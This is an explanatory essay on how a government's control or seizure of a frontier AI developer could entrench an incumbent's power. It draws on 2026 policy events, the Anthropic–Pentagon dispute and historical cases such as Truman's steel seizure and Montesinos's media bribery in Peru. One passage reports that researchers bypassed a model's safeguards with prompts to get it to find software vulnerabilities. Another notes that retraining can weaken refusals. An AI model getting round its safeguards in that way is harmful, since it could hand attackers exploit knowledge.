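# Why state control of a frontier AI developer could entrench incumbent power

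## What does it mean for a state to control an AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. As these models have become useful for hacking, intelligence work and war, governments have begun to ask how much say they should have over these companies, and whether they should at some point take one over. Governments have taken over private firms before. When a government seizes a steel mill, judges can rule against the seizure, the legislature can refuse to fund it and voters can remove the people who ordered it, and owning the mill does little to help the government stop them. An AI developer may be different, because its models could help a government watch, persuade or coerce the people who would have to reverse the takeover.

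A government might want several parts of a frontier AI developer. One is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and retrain it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but retraining can weaken those refusals. A government might also want the compute, which is the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Developers rent much of it from cloud companies, so a government that took over only the developer might still depend on those companies. The staff are also valuable because they know how to build the next model, but they can quit.

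Finally, the state would control the developer's user data and distribution. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. The statement puts the model's reach at hundreds of millions of people.

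A state controls an AI developer when its government can decide how the developer trains its models, who may use them and for what. The government need not own the company. In a seizure, the government takes this power against the owners' will. The incumbent is the person or group holding executive power when the seizure happens. A check is any person or institution that can stop, overrule or remove the incumbent, such as a court, a legislature, an electorate or an army that refuses an order.

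Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can remove or overrule the incumbent. It does not include winning re-election because voters like the incumbent's record. Entrenchment comes in degrees and can happen without anyone planning it. If a president's officials can identify opposition organisers before they meet, the president is somewhat entrenched, even if elections still go ahead and even if the state seized the developer as an honest response to a safety scare. The most extreme case is a self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power outright.

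### Degrees of control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a range of state control, and predicts that Washington will move along that range in stages. Officials would first want to see what developers are doing, then set conditions on what they release, then draw them into defence and intelligence work. They would nationalise developers outright only if all that failed or a crisis hit. From least to most government control, the main steps are voluntary testing, contract terms, restrictions on release, equity stakes, compelled production and full ownership. This order is approximate, since a small shareholding can give a government less power than a ban on release.

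Voluntary testing leaves the decisions with the company. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give federal agencies access to a new model for classified tests for 30 days before release. The order does not require a licence or give the government a veto. But The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access and constant consultation around big launches. Outsiders have had trouble judging whether this is true because the administration kept the testing framework confidential. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged the president to release the framework.

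The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it alongside President Trump, who called it "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor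 model safety'*, 2026). It gives the government no say over what the companies train or whom they serve, but it does give the administration's AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, regular meetings with them.

Contracts give a state more control, because a buyer can specify what it wants a model to do. The seller can still refuse, but it may face consequences. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

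When a state restricts a model's release, it takes that decision away from the company. The clearest case so far is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its letter, the government gave no specifics about the danger.

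A report by Amazon researchers triggered the controls. They had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and part of the government's case may still be classified. On 26 June, officials restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

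The government used its export-control authority to take a leading product off the market worldwide with a single letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats the directive as an escalation in how Washington uses export controls. An export ban cannot make a company train a different model, but the power to block a product gives the government leverage in negotiations. When access returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work beside its evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for its testing and research. Anthropic says some of this continued earlier cooperation. It also says that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and that the June directive did not meet that standard.

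Equity stakes bring a share of the profits and, depending on the terms, votes. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, the US government now holds stakes in 40 companies, most of which it acquired in little more than a year. The recent purchases began with Intel in August 2025. The government took 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, much of which Intel was already due in grants, and became its largest shareholder. Klaassen sees these purchases, unlike past bailouts, as bids for control with no exit strategy.

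OpenAI may join the list. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its equity, hoping rival developers would do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values that stake at about $42.6 billion and describes a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. A rival plan from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the stock of the most important AI companies.

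A 5% stake in OpenAI would not let a government run the company, but Axios raises the concern that it would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. Morin (2026) adds that the same government is a large customer and had, weeks earlier, asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Each role gives officials another favour to grant or withhold. The size of a stake can also understate the government's power. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto particular corporate decisions, however small the holding.

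Compelled production means that the state orders a company to make something. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require firms to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Biden administration invoked it in 2023 for a milder purpose, to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Telling a company what to train would go much further. Full ownership would give the state that power, along with the weights, the user data, the contracts and the right to hire and fire.

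### Control at a discount

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". Leading developers are worth around a trillion dollars each, but Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that compensation may be a much smaller obstacle than those valuations suggest.

If a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, seizing all of them costs $200 million. A government that only wants control can seize 51 million shares for $102 million and then choose the board and the executives. The remaining shareholders might sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property too. Porcaro thinks they would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it kept running the business much as before.

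That example assumes one vote per share, but many technology companies separate control from economic ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock and controls 61% of its votes. A nonprofit that holds 26% of OpenAI appoints the whole board. Anthropic goes further. The papers for its stock-market listing describe two shares that carry control rights but no claim to the company's economic value. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls the "Class T" share, which carries the right to appoint a majority of the directors. An entity called the Founder LLC owns the "Class F" share, which has 50.1% of the voting power.

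Under this arrangement, a hostile bidder could buy every share except the two special ones, at the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was aiming for, and still hold less than half the votes. A government with the power to take property could seize just those two. Porcaro thinks a court would assign them some value, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but that the figure could be far below $1.4 trillion. The other investors might have little claim to compensation, because Anthropic warned them in its filing that the trust may act against their financial interests.

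The plan could fail in several ways, and Porcaro considers it unlikely any time soon. Judges might be sceptical of such a novel seizure. A president acting alone might lack the authority, as President Truman did when the Supreme Court undid his seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Engineers might leave, and two shares would do nothing to stop them. If Porcaro is right about the price, courts, Congress and staff protect a developer from seizure much more than the cost does.

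### Steering without ownership

China's government has considerable control over its AI companies, though it owns few of the leading ones outright. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Companies must register their models with officials, who also review their security and data practices, influence who gets computing power, and pass on guidance through party channels. State-owned enterprises build computing centres and partner with private developers. A company in this position has strong reasons to do what the state wants, even if the state owns no shares in it.

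Beijing also has reasons to stop short of ownership. Frontier work depends on engineers who have other options, on commercial customers and on fierce competition between firms, so a developer that answered mainly to a ministry could fall behind even with plenty of chips. The Cairo Review essay predicts that if a company resisted, the government would tighten licensing, expand the party's presence inside the firm and require access for itself well before expropriating it. The essay relies heavily on official policy documents and has less detail on how particular companies have responded to pressure, so it is better evidence of what tools the government has than of how well they work. China is also weak evidence about entrenchment, because voters there could not remove the leadership even before AI arrived. The case is useful here because counting the government's shareholdings would miss nearly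 all of its control.

### Forecasts of a government-led project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop from 2025 in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy assessed the likelihood of one form of state control. Assuming that the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold appears in the United States by 2035, they estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and acquired the finished model to deploy as it saw fit.

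The average estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters gave a lower estimate (28%) than the policy experts (40%). Most of the probability was for cooperative arrangements: 14% for a consortium of developers under government leadership, 9% for a single private contractor and 4% for a government laboratory. Nationalisation of a company midway through the work accounted for 4% and legal compulsion for 3%, so the routes that look like a seizure totalled about 7%. The participants saw a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if there were one.

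Eleven people made these estimates before the events of 2026, and discussion hardly changed their first guesses. The definition of control matters more than these limitations. A White House that could halt a training run but had no claim on the model would not have met it, and neither would the Fable 5 directive. The 34% is therefore an estimate for one demanding form of state control, and the chance of control in the wider sense must be higher.

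### The argument in four premises

How much control an incumbent would need depends on what it is for. A veto over releases, such as the government used in June 2026, can keep a model away from the public, but it does not by itself put the model to work for the president. The case for worrying about entrenchment starts further along, where officials can direct what a developer trains and choose who uses the result. They might get there through ownership, through two special shares or through pressure of the Chinese kind. The case has four premises, and the last is also its conclusion:

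1. Control of a frontier AI developer gives an incumbent capabilities for surveillance, persuasion and force that the incumbent would otherwise lack. The gain is largest with exclusive access, meaning the use of AI capabilities that nobody else has. It shrinks if the government could have bought the same service anyway, or if rivals can use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, that is nearly as good.
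2. Those capabilities weaken the checks on the incumbent. Opponents find it harder to organise, voters find it harder to learn what is going on, and the incumbent depends less on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.
3. The same checks are what could end or reverse the seizure. Any recovery path, meaning a sequence of steps by which others could do so, needs some of them to be working: a judge whose ruling officials obey, a legislature that can withhold money, an election that the incumbent can lose.
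4. Reversal therefore grows less likely the longer the incumbent holds the developer and uses it in these ways.

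## Which seized assets have helped governments stay in power?

Leaders have seized steel mills, oil fields and television stations. A steel mill gives a government steel, but an oil field gives it money to spend on soldiers, supporters or bribes, and a television station lets the government decide what voters hear about it. These seizures offer a rough test of the second premise, that control of the right asset weakens the checks on whoever holds it. None of them involved AI, and each only partly resembles the seizure of an AI developer.

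### The steel mills in 1952

In the winter of 1951, while US troops were fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board. The union accepted the board's recommendations in March 1952, but the companies rejected them, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

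Little changed inside the mills, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Sawyer told the presidents of the seized companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Truman's order let the companies keep collecting revenue and paying dividends, and required Sawyer to return the plants once the government no longer needed them. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and sent a second message twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

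The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a federal district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the plants, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard argument on 12 May and ruled against the president by six votes to three on 2 June. Truman returned the mills that day, 55 days after taking them. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

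Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government take over plants to prevent strikes. The government's lawyers argued that a president has "inherent power" to act in an emergency. Black answered that taking private property to keep production going was a decision for lawmakers, even in wartime. Some of his colleagues went less far. Justice Tom Clark thought presidents have extensive emergency powers but must follow any procedure Congress has set for the situation, and here Congress had set three. The dissenters would have let the seizure stand because of the war.

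Ending the seizure depended on several people, any of whom could have failed to act. The owners had to be free to sue, a district judge had to rule against a wartime president, and the Supreme Court had to take up the case within days. Congress did nothing in the spring of 1952, but the Court's majority relied heavily on a vote Congress had taken five years earlier. Truman and Sawyer then had to obey the ruling, which a later president might not do.

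Control of the steel mills gave Truman no hold over any of these people. He could not use the mills to find out what the companies' lawyers were planning or which justice was wavering, or to change what newspapers printed about the case. If he had wanted to defy the ruling and his officials had refused to help, the mills could not have replaced them. Truman did have some power over his opponents, but it came from being president. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson observed that presidents dominate public attention and lead a party as well as a government, and that their influence over public opinion often cancels out the people meant to restrain them. Seizing the mills did not add to that influence, but seizing an asset that did would be more dangerous.

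The case is less reassuring than it looks, partly because Truman acted without authorization from Congress. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions" in court, so the ruling would offer an AI developer much less protection if Congress had voted for the takeover. Truman could also have tried existing statutes. One allowed presidents to seize plants that failed to fill defence orders. Another, the Defense Production Act, had a seizure procedure that the government chose not to use because it considered it too cumbersome for the crisis.

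The steel companies were also unusually well placed to resist, because they had money, an obvious injury and a strong motive to sue. The government argued that they did not need an immediate ruling because they could claim compensation later. The Court rejected this because the damage caused by government operation of a going business is hard to measure. In an AI seizure, much of the damage might fall on people who own no shares, such as an opposition party whose plans the government has read. Shareholders who had accepted a good price would have little reason to sue for that party. Truman gave up control of the mills when he returned them, but a government could return an AI developer and keep a copy of the model weights.

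### Oil and the survival of rulers

Oil has given many rulers revenue they could use against their opponents. A handful of private Western companies once dominated the industry. Governments began taking it over in the 1950s, nationalisations peaked in the 1970s, and state companies now control about 90% of the world's oil and gas reserves, according to a book roundtable in the Texas National Security Review (2021). According to a review of the same book in War on the Rocks, an authoritarian ruler would want the revenue to pay off potential challengers and fund the repression of those who refuse the money.

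In "NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival", a chapter of *Power Grab* (2020), the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi tests whether nationalisation helps leaders stay in power. He first examines whether a state captures more oil revenue when its own company runs production than when private firms do, then whether leaders in those states are more likely to stay in office. Testing the two steps separately makes the mechanism easier to check, because extra revenue could not explain why leaders survived if nationalisation didn't raise revenue.

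The difficulty is that leaders choose when to nationalise. In *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, Mahdavi (2014) modelled that choice for 65 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005, counting a country as having nationalised when it set up a national oil company. Oil prices, political institutions, nationalisations in other countries and a belief that existing contracts shared revenue unfairly helped predict the choice. For the book, Mahdavi combined data on national oil companies with structured interviews of oil experts, using Bayesian statistics, which can merge expert judgement and numerical data into one estimate. How long leaders expected to stay in power mattered for the decision.

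According to Texas National Security Review's summary of the argument, weak leaders are the most likely to nationalise oil, once they learn that their contracts with private companies are unfair. Earlier scholars had argued the reverse, that because nationalisation is risky, only leaders who have already consolidated power can attempt it. If insecure leaders nationalise, a simple comparison with leaders who did not will understate what the oil did for them, because they start out closer to losing office. The comparison will overstate the effect if secure leaders nationalise, since they would have lasted anyway. Oil prices can also distort it, because a leader who nationalises during a boom may survive because of the boom.

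Muammar Gaddafi fits Mahdavi's account of nationalisation as an insecure leader's gamble. He had ruled for only a few years when he began seizing Libya's oil, and he stayed in power until 2011. But a single case is not enough to separate the effect of seizing the oil from the effect of having it.

The timing of giant oil and gas discoveries gives a cleaner measure of how much oil helps a ruler stay in power, because rulers control it much less than they control nationalisation. *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (Brausmann and Grieg, 2023) uses this timing, starting from a model in which a ruler and an opposition both spend on weapons. Their arsenals determine who would win a coup, and the opposition chooses when to attempt one. In the model, a discovery makes the ruler richer, so the ruler arms more heavily, the opposition waits longer, and an attempt is less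 likely to succeed.

The data on autocrats matched those predictions. A large discovery cut the hazard of overthrow, meaning the risk that a ruler still in office falls at a given moment, by 30–50%, and more than doubled the remaining time in power. For an autocrat with a 10% chance of falling in any year, a discovery would lower that chance to 5–7% and raise the chance of lasting another decade from about 35% to 48–60%. Discoveries are not purely a matter of luck, since oil companies may prefer to explore in countries where they expect the government to last. Still, these results are much harder to explain by saying that strong rulers had chosen to become rich.

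An asset such as oil can therefore entrench a ruler without directly weakening any check on their power. How far this applies to AI developers depends on the government. Oil money greatly strengthens a ruler whose state has few other sources of income. The US government already collects trillions of dollars a year in taxes, and Congress decides how it may spend them, so a developer's profits would probably do little to keep a president in power. Those profits would also be less secure than oil revenue, because engineers can resign and customers can switch to a rival.

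Rulers who use oil money to stay in power also depend on the people they pay. A general who is offered a fortune can refuse it, or take it and break the bargain. Few rulers have left good records of whom they paid and how much, but such records exist for Peru in the 1990s.

### What Peru's spy chief paid for

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990. Two years later he carried out a self-coup, closing Congress and suspending the constitution. Elections returned in 1995 and Fujimori won, but much of the real power lay with Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service. Montesinos bribed judges, legislators and the owners of newspapers and television channels. He demanded receipts, made some recipients sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings to have proof of their complicity.

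In *How to Subvert Democracy*, the economists McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare what Montesinos paid to control each check on power. They reasoned that if he paid more for one than another, he must have thought it more important or found it harder to replace. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term, and come from receipts, video transcripts, congressional inquiries and interviews. The figures for judges are the least complete.

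| Check | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000, for judges of all ranks | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | Less than $300,000 for a majority | Ten defectors |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest channels | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

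The last column explains much of the difference in price. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bought twelve opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay and inform on their colleagues. If any one of them had asked for too much, he would have found another. But he needed every large television channel, because even one he hadn't bought could have exposed him, so each owner could bargain hard.

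Montesinos bought close supervision of television news. His contract with Channel 2 let him review each day's news before it aired and barred the channel from mentioning a candidate for president or Congress without his written approval. He met the television owners daily at 12:30 to plan the evening news. When none of their channels covered an opposition candidate's press conference, he remarked that "it never existed".

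McMillan and Zoido attribute the large bribes paid to television owners more to television's effect on the public than to the owners' wealth. A citizen who learns of a crime by the government has little reason to protest alone. Once a broadcast has shown the crime to everybody, each viewer knows that the others know, and a large protest becomes possible. Judges and opposition politicians also depend on broadcasts, because much of their power over a government comes from the threat of exposure. McMillan and Zoido accept that wealth played some part, since a few thousand dollars would not have impressed a rich owner, but they point out that the channels were deep in debt, which made their owners easier to bribe.

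McMillan and Zoido argue that controlling the media is valuable to a ruler by itself and more valuable if he also controls the judges, but that controlling the judges has no value to him while the media are free.

That last claim is probably too strong, because Montesinos used a judge to capture a television channel. In 1997, Channel 2 reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents for talking to the press, and that Montesinos earned far more than his salary. The majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, was a naturalized Peruvian born in Israel. The Interior Ministry revoked his citizenship, and Peruvian law did not allow foreigners to own a television channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Six months earlier, Ivcher had turned down a $19 million bribe that would have given the government a veto over his news programmes.

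Of these cases, this one is the closest to the seizure of an AI developer. Peru's government took an information business from an owner who had refused to cooperate, by applying an ordinary rule about foreign ownership. A judge had ruled against the president in the steel mills case, but in Ivcher's case a judge helped the government. After the takeover, his old channel broadcast propaganda for the people who had taken it. The seizure led to demonstrations in Lima, a protest from Peru's bishops and condemnation by the US House of Representatives. Fujimori also withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court held a hearing on the case. Despite this opposition, Ivcher did not get his channel back while the government lasted.

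The government fell in 2000, three and a half months after Fujimori won his third term in an election widely regarded as rigged. A tape showed Montesinos paying $15,000 to an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape, and two other congressmen obtained it and played it at a press conference on 14 September. Montesinos told Fujimori to be patient, saying they had the press under control. But he had never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, which played the tape over and over. Activists put up large screens in the streets so others could watch. The bribed channels began to show the tape too, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

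Exposure alone does not explain Fujimori's fall. In Ukraine, recordings released the same year captured President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. In Peru, the economy had slowed, the election had already united the opposition, and the evidence included film of a man counting out cash, which is hard to deny. Captured television helped Fujimori keep power, but he had partly taken that power by force, closing Congress and gaining control of the courts years before the payments in these records.

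The danger of a seizure depends much more on whether the government can use the asset to weaken the checks on its power than on the asset's value or its importance to the economy. Steel went into nearly every American weapon, yet Truman lost control of the mills less than two months after seizing them. Two of the television channels that Montesinos controlled had trouble repaying a bank debt of about $13 million, but they helped him silence the people who might have removed him.

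Seizing an AI developer would resemble Truman's takeover of the steel mills if officials used its models to design aircraft parts, but it would be more like the capture of Channel 2 if they used them to read citizens' private conversations or changed how a chatbot answers questions about the president. A steel mill can't be used for surveillance or propaganda. A government can do all of these things with the same model weights, and people outside the company might not be able to tell which it was doing.

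The Peruvian case is also partly reassuring. Montesinos bought every large channel, but one small channel he hadn't bought was still enough to hurt him. A government that seized one of several frontier developers would control only one of the sources people consult, and newspapers, broadcasters and rival models could still contradict it. The size of Montesinos's network was another weakness. He dealt with more than 1,600 people, any of whom might have betrayed him, and he watched the news himself to check that the channels kept their promises. Software that checked scripts and kept the accounts would have left fewer people able to steal a tape.

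### Who inherits the tools

Fujimori's government captured television for its own use. In Germany, Chancellor Franz von Papen's cabinet, which governed by presidential decree without a parliamentary majority, brought radio under central state control in 1932. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government inherited that system, so it did not need to build one or take one from private owners.

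In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) estimated radio's effect on support for the Nazis by comparing areas with and without access to it. While the Weimar Republic's government was broadcasting political news favourable to itself, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in the areas with radio. After Hitler took office, the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and access to radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for the last competitive election, held in March 1933.

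The speed of the reversal makes the finding more convincing. Places with good reception may have differed from other places in many ways, such as being richer or closer to a city. But such differences change slowly and would have pushed votes in roughly the same direction in 1932 and 1933, whereas control of the broadcasts changed within weeks. Nazi violence and the suppression of opposition newspapers also affected the March election, but they could explain the reversal only if they were heavier in areas with radio.

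Radio's influence had limits. The Weimar government's favourable broadcasts slowed the Nazis' rise but did not stop it. Adena and colleagues found that, after the Nazis had established their rule, their antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history and reduced support for the message where antisemitism had historically been weak. A chatbot can adapt its answers to each user, whereas a radio station sends every listener the same programme, but only experiments can show how much more persuasive that makes the chatbot.

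Hitler also inherited emergency powers. As Jackson described in his opinion in the steel case, the Weimar constitution allowed the German president to suspend individual rights temporarily when public order was in danger. Governments of every political colour used this power, more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler then persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights again, and nobody restored them. Jackson contrasted this with Britain, where Parliament gave ministers sweeping powers in both world wars but supervised their use and could dismiss the ministers who held them. He concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

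President Truman seized the steel mills to get steelworkers a raise and keep the furnaces running. Justice William O. Douglas warned that another president might use the same power to hold down wages and curb unions. Like Douglas's warning, the argument about AI does not depend on a president having bad intentions. A government might take over a developer after a frightening accident, use it responsibly for three years and then lose an election. The winner would inherit the developer, including its retrained models, its user data and a staff accustomed to taking instructions from officials.

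The same is true of arrangements well short of a seizure. In January 2029 the next president, whoever that is, will inherit the precedent set by the ban on Claude Fable 5, along with the promises Anthropic made to get the model back on the market, if they are still in force.

Governments may build a tool even when they can see that their opponents could later take power and turn it against them. German ministers centralised radio in 1932 even though they could see that the Nazis, who became the largest party in parliament that July, might one day control it. Once a government has seized an AI developer, believing that its opponents would misuse it gives the government one more reason not to hand it over.

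## What does control add to what a government can already buy?

A government may have no reason to seize an AI developer that is willing to sell to it. Peru's government took Channel 2 from its owner only after he had turned down a bribe, and it let the owners who accepted its money keep their channels. A government that wants AI can pay for the best models, hire engineers and rent data centres. If it can get everything it wants that way, seizing a developer would add little to its power, and the argument's first premise would fail.

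The objection assumes that the seller is willing to sell. In early 2026 the US government wanted something that Anthropic refused to sell, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of how much a seller's refusal matters.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department worked under looser rules than ordinary customers. Its staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The rules still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous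 warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these rules. It could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If officials had broken the contract, the company would probably not have found out. An ordinary purchase therefore gives a government a great deal, especially if it is willing to break the contract. But the department still depended on Anthropic to train each new version.

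In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on a new department platform, GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

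According to the radio station WFMD, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either of the prohibited uses, whether mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was over who should decide how the military could use Claude. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Even if the department promises to stay within the law, the executive's own lawyers judge, at least at first, what the law allows.

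Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" when he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring the company a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous for the department to use, even though compelling Anthropic to provide it would imply that the department can't do without it.

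Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that relied on it. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

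The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the law can force a developer to lift its restrictions. Anthropic still faced consequences for refusing. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it, and it estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

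### Two courts and two laws

The department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. The older one, section 3252 of the defence code, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

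On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's ban, the order to contractors and the section 3252 label. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means.

Lin made her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She relied mainly on what officials had written. In a four-page memo, the government's only detailed justification, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government produced no evidence that Anthropic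 had any means of doing so. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the 2018-law label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September they upheld the label 2–1.

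In the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

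According to extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the majority held that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. The majority also gave no weight to Anthropic's lack of a remote "kill switch", because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using old versions forever.

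The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but found that the campaigning had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept buying from it. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and excluded Anthropic only when the company turned down a contract term.

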